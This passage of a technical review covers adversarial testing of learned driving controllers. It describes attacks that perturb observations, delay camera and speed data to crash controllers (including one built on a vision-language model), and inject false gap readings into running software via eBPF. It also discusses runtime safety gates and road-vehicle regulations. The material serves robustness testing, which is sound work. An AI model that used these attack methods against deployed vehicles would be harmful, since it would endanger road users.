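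If every part of the system responds smoothly to its input, the attacker can calculate which change would do the most harm. Shields and switches respond in jumps, so this calculation often fails even when a harmful change exists. The tester then needs either an attacker that learns by trial and error or falsification, which is a search for the run with the lowest robustness value.

Several checks can reveal a weak attacker. A trained attacker should do more harm than random changes of the same size, and at least as much harm when given a larger budget, because it can still make the smaller changes. The tester should train the attacker several times from different starting points, report the worst result, and train it again after every change to the gate.

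### Three studies of attacked driving controllers

Three recent studies tested learned driving controllers under attack. None of them tested an action gate.

| Study | What protects the car? | Does the attacker adapt to the defence? |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble defence (2025) | A runtime filter for observations | No |
| IGCARL (2025) | A controller trained to resist attacks | Yes during training; unclear in the final comparison |
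| Split temporal adversary (2026) | Nothing, or a controller trained to resist attacks | It learns against each finished controller |

Mohan, Rößle and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning with an Ensemble Defense Approach*, cleaned the observations before the controller received them. They trained the controller in highway-env for 6,000 episodes. It received 25 numbers about the traffic and chose among five actions, such as changing lane or slowing down. The attack moved each number slightly in the direction that most harmed the controller's decision.

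The defence averages three versions of each observation: one with random noise added, one produced by an autoencoder (a network trained to reproduce normal observations), and one that keeps only the main patterns found in normal data. The table shows the share of 100 episodes that ended in a collision.

| Scenario | No attack | Attack, no defence | Best single method | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
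| Motorway | 3% | 50% | 24% | 9% |
| Merging | 1% | 69% | 39% | 2% |

The improvement is too large to be chance, but the exact rates are uncertain. Nine crashes in 100 runs are compatible with a true rate between about 4% and 16%. The study reports a standard deviation of 0.01 for this result, but 100 yes-or-no outcomes with a 9% rate would have a standard deviation of about 0.29, so the reported figure cannot be used to judge the uncertainty. On the motorway, the defence raised the mean reward from 5.9 to only 18.4, compared with 30.6 without an attack. The results include no runs with the defence on and the attack off, so they do not show how much the filter harms normal driving.

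The main weakness is that the attacker calculated its changes for the unprotected controller, without accounting for the filter that then altered them. An attacker who knew about the filter could include all three methods in the calculation and average over many samples of the random noise. Mohan and colleagues plan to test stronger attacks.

In *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles*, Fan, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained a controller called IGCARL against an attacker that learned to plan over several steps. The attacker received a reward only for collisions. At each step, it chose a target action for the car and searched for a small change in the observation that would push the controller towards that action.

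IGCARL learned under two constraints. Its actions on true observations had to carry a low collision risk, as estimated by the attacker's network, and its actions had to stay similar when the attacker changed the observation. The researchers tested it in SUMO on left turns across oncoming traffic, with 200 episodes per evaluation. The table shows how often each controller completed the turn.

| Controller | No attack | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.03 | ε = 0.05 |
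|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, standard training | 100% | 41.3% | 3.5% | 1.0% |
| SAC, standard training | 100% | 99.2% | 35.4% | 6.5% |
| SAC with a limit on safety cost | 100% | 98.5% | 16.8% | 4.8% |
| DARRL, an earlier robust controller | 98.5% | 97.4% | 57.3% | 68.2% |
| IGCARL | 100% | 96.0% | 74.5% | 87.2% |

The limit on safety cost did not protect against these attacks, since SAC completed more turns without it at every budget. IGCARL did much better at the two larger budgets, but it still crashed in 12.8% of runs at ε = 0.05. The paper's headline gain of "at least 27.9%" is relative. The difference from DARRL is 19 percentage points at ε = 0.05, and DARRL did slightly better at ε = 0.01.

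Both robust controllers also did better at ε = 0.05 than at 0.03, which should not happen if the same controller faces the strongest attack each budget allows. The attacker may have failed to find the best attack at the larger budget, or the researchers may have trained a different controller for each budget. The paper does not say whether the attacker was retrained against each finished controller, so IGCARL's worst-case performance could be lower than reported.

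Another result shows why testers need both completion and collision rates. At ε = 0.03, a controller trained with TD3, another standard algorithm, completed only 3.4% of turns but crashed in just 45%. About half of its runs ended with neither a crash nor a completed turn.

The split temporal adversary is a better example of an adaptive test. This attack by Xiong and Chang delayed camera or speed data and raised one controller's collision rate from 6.8% to 35.6%. The researchers trained each controller in CARLA without attacks, then froze it while the attacker practised against it for 800,000 steps. The attacker could observe the action the controller would have taken with the true data, but not the controller's weights. It could attack up to 30 times per episode, each time replacing either the image or the numerical data with a version from ten steps earlier.

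The study also tested a driving controller built on a vision-language model. The controller crashed in 2% of runs without an attack and in 0% to 2% under random delays or altered values. The crash rate rose to 62% when the attacker learned when to attack, so a tester who used only the simpler attacks would have judged the controller safe.

The other differences are less certain. Against the controller trained with SAC, the delay attack caused collisions in 18.2% of episodes and the altered values in 16.8%. With 250 episodes each, chance could easily explain that gap. Every rate should also be a multiple of 0.4%, but 18.2% is not, so the table may contain an error or the rate may come from a different number of episodes.

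Xiong and Chang also point out that driving systems often match camera and speed data by timestamp, which an attacker may be able to forge. Tests should therefore include delayed data, some with true timestamps and some with forged ones. A useful next experiment would be to add a gate to these controllers and retrain the attacker.

### Injecting attacks into running software

Adaptive tests need a way to change data inside a running system, and engineers may not have the source code of every part. *RIVER* (Facchinetti, Rossi and colleagues) describes a tool that changes this data with eBPF, a Linux technology that lets a privileged program read and change another program's memory. The tester specifies which variables to watch, which to change and when. The tested program needs no modification or recompiling.

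In one example, a simulated car followed another under the rule

gap − 1.4 × speed ≥ 4 m

which requires 32 m at 20 m/s. From the 300th step, RIVER replaced the true gap with a larger one. The car accelerated and broke the rule. The car's controller was a conventional one that plans ahead with a model, but the same method would work with a learned controller.

RIVER can also act as an enforcer. In a simulated fuel system that responded too weakly to the accelerator, it increased the pedal signal while the system was running. It can also calculate robustness values and search for inputs that break a rule, so one tool can cover attack, monitoring and response.

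In the car example, reading and changing the data took 3.01 microseconds of each one-millisecond cycle, or 0.3%. This does not include the time the tester's program needs to choose an attack and send it over the network. RIVER applies a change only if the message arrives in time.

The tester should run two tests on a gated controller, using the same false gap reading in each. In the first, only the controller receives the reading, and the gate should stop the resulting dangerous command. In the second, the gate receives it too, which shows whether the gate's allowance for sensor errors is large enough.

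### Runtime checks in driverless fleets

Most physical tests of gated learned controllers have used small machines, such as the quadrotor that followed a ground vehicle. Companies that operate driverless cars on public roads also use runtime checks, but their controllers may not have been trained with reinforcement learning.

Zoox has a separate collision check with its own perception software. According to the company's safety case, reproduced in CleanTechnica's *The Zoox Safety Case Framework* (2026), the check determines whether the main system's planned path is safe and whether to intervene. This is similar to the response gates studied in this field. Separate perception software helps if the main system misreads a scene, but not if both programs receive the same false data from a shared sensor.

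*Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (Waymo, 2025) describes a separate onboard layer that verifies paths proposed by a generative machine learning model. Waymo (2026) explains that this layer also uses AI and monitors every proposed path. A learned check can handle situations that are hard to describe with formulas, but it needs the same testing as the learned driver. Pairing it with a deliberately reckless driver would show whether it can prevent crashes on its own.

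Zoox adds up the estimated risks of its system and compares the total with crash data for human drivers. In Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026), the company says that 3 million miles of driving have given it high confidence in its predictions. Axios notes that the safety case reflects the company's own methods and is not an independent certification. At an average of 30 miles an hour, 3 million miles take 100,000 hours. Even with no deaths, Zoox could conclude from that much driving only that the death rate is below about 3 per 100,000 hours, which is 300 times the EU's indicative figure. The safety case must therefore rely mainly on simulation and analysis.

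Slow driving also needs testing. In May 2025, Zoox recalled software that could lose track of a person lying beside a stationary or very slow vehicle and then let the vehicle drive off. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), filed with the US road safety regulator NHTSA, mentions a separate system that detects impacts and alerts remote staff. Such a system can limit harm after a collision, but a gate has to recognise the person before the car moves. A test that measures only the distance to the vehicle ahead would miss this hazard.

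### What standards and laws require

As of December 2026, road-vehicle rules require manufacturers to manage many of the risks that a gate addresses, but they generally leave the design to the manufacturer.

| Rule | What it covers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Hazards from the limits of a system that works as designed, and from foreseeable misuse | Voluntary standard |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Cybersecurity from design to the end of support | Voluntary standard |
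| UN Regulations 155 and 156 | Cybersecurity and software updates | In force |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Approval of driverless systems | In force, with amendments |
| Draft UN Regulation 185 | Approval of automated driving systems | Not yet in force |

Under ISO 21448, engineers identify conditions that could trigger dangerous behaviour and show that the remaining risk is acceptable. Under ISO/SAE 21434, they analyse possible attacks, rate their likelihood and impact, and choose and test countermeasures. If a camera misjudges the gap, the error falls under ISO 21448 when chance reflections cause it and under ISO/SAE 21434 when an attacker causes it by projecting a pattern. A test plan for a gate should therefore cover both causes.

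In the EU, Regulation 2022/1426 makes several demands that affect a gate and its fallback:

- The system must detect its own faults and stop the vehicle safely if it can no longer drive.
- During such a stop, it should aim to brake at no more than 4 m/s², except after a severe failure. From 20 m/s, this takes five seconds and 50 m.
- The vehicle may move again only after self-checks or an operator confirm that the cause of the stop has gone.
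- It must meet UN Regulation 155 on cybersecurity and UN Regulation 156 on software updates.
- It must record events such as emergency manoeuvres, safety stops and system failures, and protect these records from manipulation.

The required timestamps need to be accurate only to within one second, and a typical gate makes ten decisions in that time. The list of events also omits small corrections to a command. Engineers who want to calculate intervention rates or detection delays therefore need a more detailed log.

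EU law has so far allowed driverless vehicles only in small series, with at most 1,500 registrations per vehicle type each year. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) began to lift this limit for automated valet parking. The vehicle may drive at no more than 30 km/h while parking itself and must avoid every collision with an obstacle in its path. The prescribed tests include placing the smallest detectable object behind a curve and at the bottom of a ramp. The approval authority sets the criteria for passing.

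Driver-assistance systems come under different rules. Under UN Regulation No. 171, the driver remains responsible and must pay constant attention to the road. In the European Union, the regulation applies only if a manufacturer fits such a system. The same learned controller can therefore face different requirements depending on whether a human must supervise it.

Broader rules are close to taking effect. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that in June a UN forum approved the first global regulations for automated driving. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems current state of play* (2026), manufacturers must show that their system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. They do this with a safety case (a structured argument backed by evidence) instead of a fixed set of tests.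 CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* adds that manufacturers will need audited safety management, credible tests and continuous monitoring in service.

The United Nations (2026) sent the draft of Regulation 185 to member countries on July 30. The regulation will take effect unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, so the earliest date is the end of January 2027. A parallel global technical regulation, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026), requires evidence from simulation, test tracks and real roads.
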